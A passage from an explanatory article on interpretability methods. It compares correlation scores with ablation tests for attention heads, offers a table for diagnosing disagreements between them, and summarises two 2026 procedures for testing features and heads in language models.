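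The principle is sound, but these results support it less clearly than the induction columns suggest. After subtracting the effect of removing random heads, the 0.5-billion model depended more on its induction heads when trained with exercises (14.1 points) than without them (10.4). The smallest model got 17% better when it lost random heads, so its results are very noisy. In the largest model, training on natural text alone produced earlier and higher peaks in the induction scores. The version trained this way also did better on the tasks and lost more in the knockout, so correlation and knockouts agree there.

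Sabry and Belz found that removing induction heads did more damage than removing random ones at every model size. This does not necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt, who saw the same result before they spared heads that also carry function vectors. Sabry and Belz's main experiments did not spare those heads. Their knockouts also removed more than the nominal top 2% of heads in each layer. A layer has only 12 to 24 heads, so they must have removed at least one per layer, which is about 8% of all heads in the smallest model and 4% in the largest.

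The evidence suggests that induction heads help models reuse text from their context and that, in larger models, function vector heads are mainly responsible for learning a task from examples. The disagreement came from treating these two abilities as one and from using two scores that tend to select similar heads. Neither score identifies which features the heads read.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

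The table below lists four common patterns, with their possible causes and the tests that tell them apart.

| Pattern | Possible causes | Tests that tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| High correlation, no knockout effect | The head reads something that accompanies the feature. It reads the feature, but the answer doesn't depend on it. Other components make up for the loss. The measure can't register the head. | Subtract the feature from the head's input and record the head's own output. If the output changes, knock out the head together with suspected backups. Check that the measure responds to a component known to matter. |
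| Knockout effect, low correlation | The head does something general that many tasks need. It reads the feature only in some contexts, or with effects of opposite sign. The correlation compared the wrong token positions. | Compare the damage on texts with and without the feature, and on an unrelated task. Recompute the correlation separately for each context, and for queries, keys and values. |
| Strong weights, no effect | The feature never meets the query, key or gate value it needs. Other inputs cancel it. The softmax is saturated. The head responds, but nothing later uses its output. | Find real texts where the feature and its partner are both active. Subtract the feature there, and compare the change in the head's scores, its attention weights, its output and the final answer. |
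| Effect under one replacement value only | The model needs a constant part of the head's output. The replacement inserts false information. The average comes from texts that all contain the feature. | Use an average from similar texts without the feature, then resample from matched texts. Compare the effect on texts with and without the feature. |

It helps to check the experiment itself before working through a row. Huang's test for a knockout in the wrong place takes a few lines of code. Another quick check is to remove a whole layer. If the result stays the same to every decimal place, the measured quantity probably comes from a point before that layer. This check would have raised the question about Geneformer immediately.

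The first row is the most common case and the easiest to misread. If subtracting the feature from a head's input doesn't change the head's output, the head may still be a silent backup. If the output does change, the head reads the feature, even if no knockout ever affects the answer. Whether that head belongs on a map depends on whether the map is meant to show what components respond to or what the model's answers rely on.

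Momentum share in Rai and Ganguly's particle classifier is an example of the second row. The early heads in Huang's copying task are another example. They probably do a general job, since removing them also hurt performance on the addition problems.

In the fourth row, the likely cause depends on which knockout shows the effect. An effect that appears only under zero ablation usually points to the loss of the constant part of the output, which may be what happened with the hobbyist's induction feature. An effect that appears only when the replacement comes from another text suggests that the replacement introduced false information.

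### Two published procedures

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) proposes five stages for studying a feature. The researcher states in advance what would count as success, extracts candidate features, tests them by intervention, repeats the tests under changed conditions, and measures how well the features work as monitors in a realistic setting. Munigety demonstrates all five stages on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small.

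The candidates were features from a small SAE that each fired when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one lowered the difference between the two names' logits by about 0.7 on prompts with that answer and had almost no effect on others. But with 15 removed at once, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. Together they explained only 31% of the variation in the residual stream at that point, so the model may hold much of the relevant information elsewhere.

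Munigety also compared each feature's selectivity with how much removing it mattered. More selective features tended to matter less, with a correlation of −0.56, but this rests on only ten features and isn't significant at the 5% level. The rank correlation for the same ten is about −0.41. The selectivity measure is also a ratio, so it becomes enormous whenever a feature is nearly inactive in the comparison condition. The data don't establish that selective features matter less, but they don't support ranking features by selectivity.

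In the fourth stage, Munigety reworded the prompts. The features fired almost as strongly as before and still detected the right name perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The main name-moving head barely changed, recovering 0.96 of the difference between prompts compared with 1.02 originally. A correlation can therefore hold under new conditions while the causal effect behind it shrinks. This case, which my table doesn't include, is a good reason to repeat both kinds of test whenever the texts change.

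Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asks a harder question about heads that have already passed several tests. Quirke calls the study a stress test and applies it to simple problems, such as arithmetic with clock times, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It separates four kinds of evidence:

1. Knocking out the head damages the behaviour.
2. A classifier can read the task from the head's output.
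3. Restoring the head's normal output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. Moving the output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the computation from the original one.

In one case, knocking out five heads in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock problems by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of problem. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt undid 82% of the damage from removing that head. Quirke then moved that output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but using the output from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.338, so the patch had moved something more general than "add". The head is in the model's first layer, where it can read only token embeddings, so it probably passes on information about the words of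 the prompt.

Quirke's main table contains eight heads or groups whose own output repaired most of the damage, but none of them passed the fourth test. The full version of that test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. The test may also be too hard. Even a function vector known to work, which raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. So Quirke doesn't claim that the heads lack reusable computation.

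Quirke's fourth test checks what a head's output carries, while the table's central test checks what the head responds to. A head can fail the first and pass the second. Suppose a head reads "subtract" through its query and uses it only to decide which number to attend to. Its output carries the number but not the operation, so moving that output to another prompt would not transfer subtraction. Removing the feature from the head's query would still change where it attends.

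Munigety's procedure has a similar gap. Its third stage patches the outputs of heads and separately removes features from the residual stream, but it doesn't connect the two tests, so it can't show which head reads the feature for "Mary". Subtracting that feature from the query, key and value inputs of one later head at a time would show this. The SAE is at layer 9 of a 12-layer model, so there are at most 36 heads to test.
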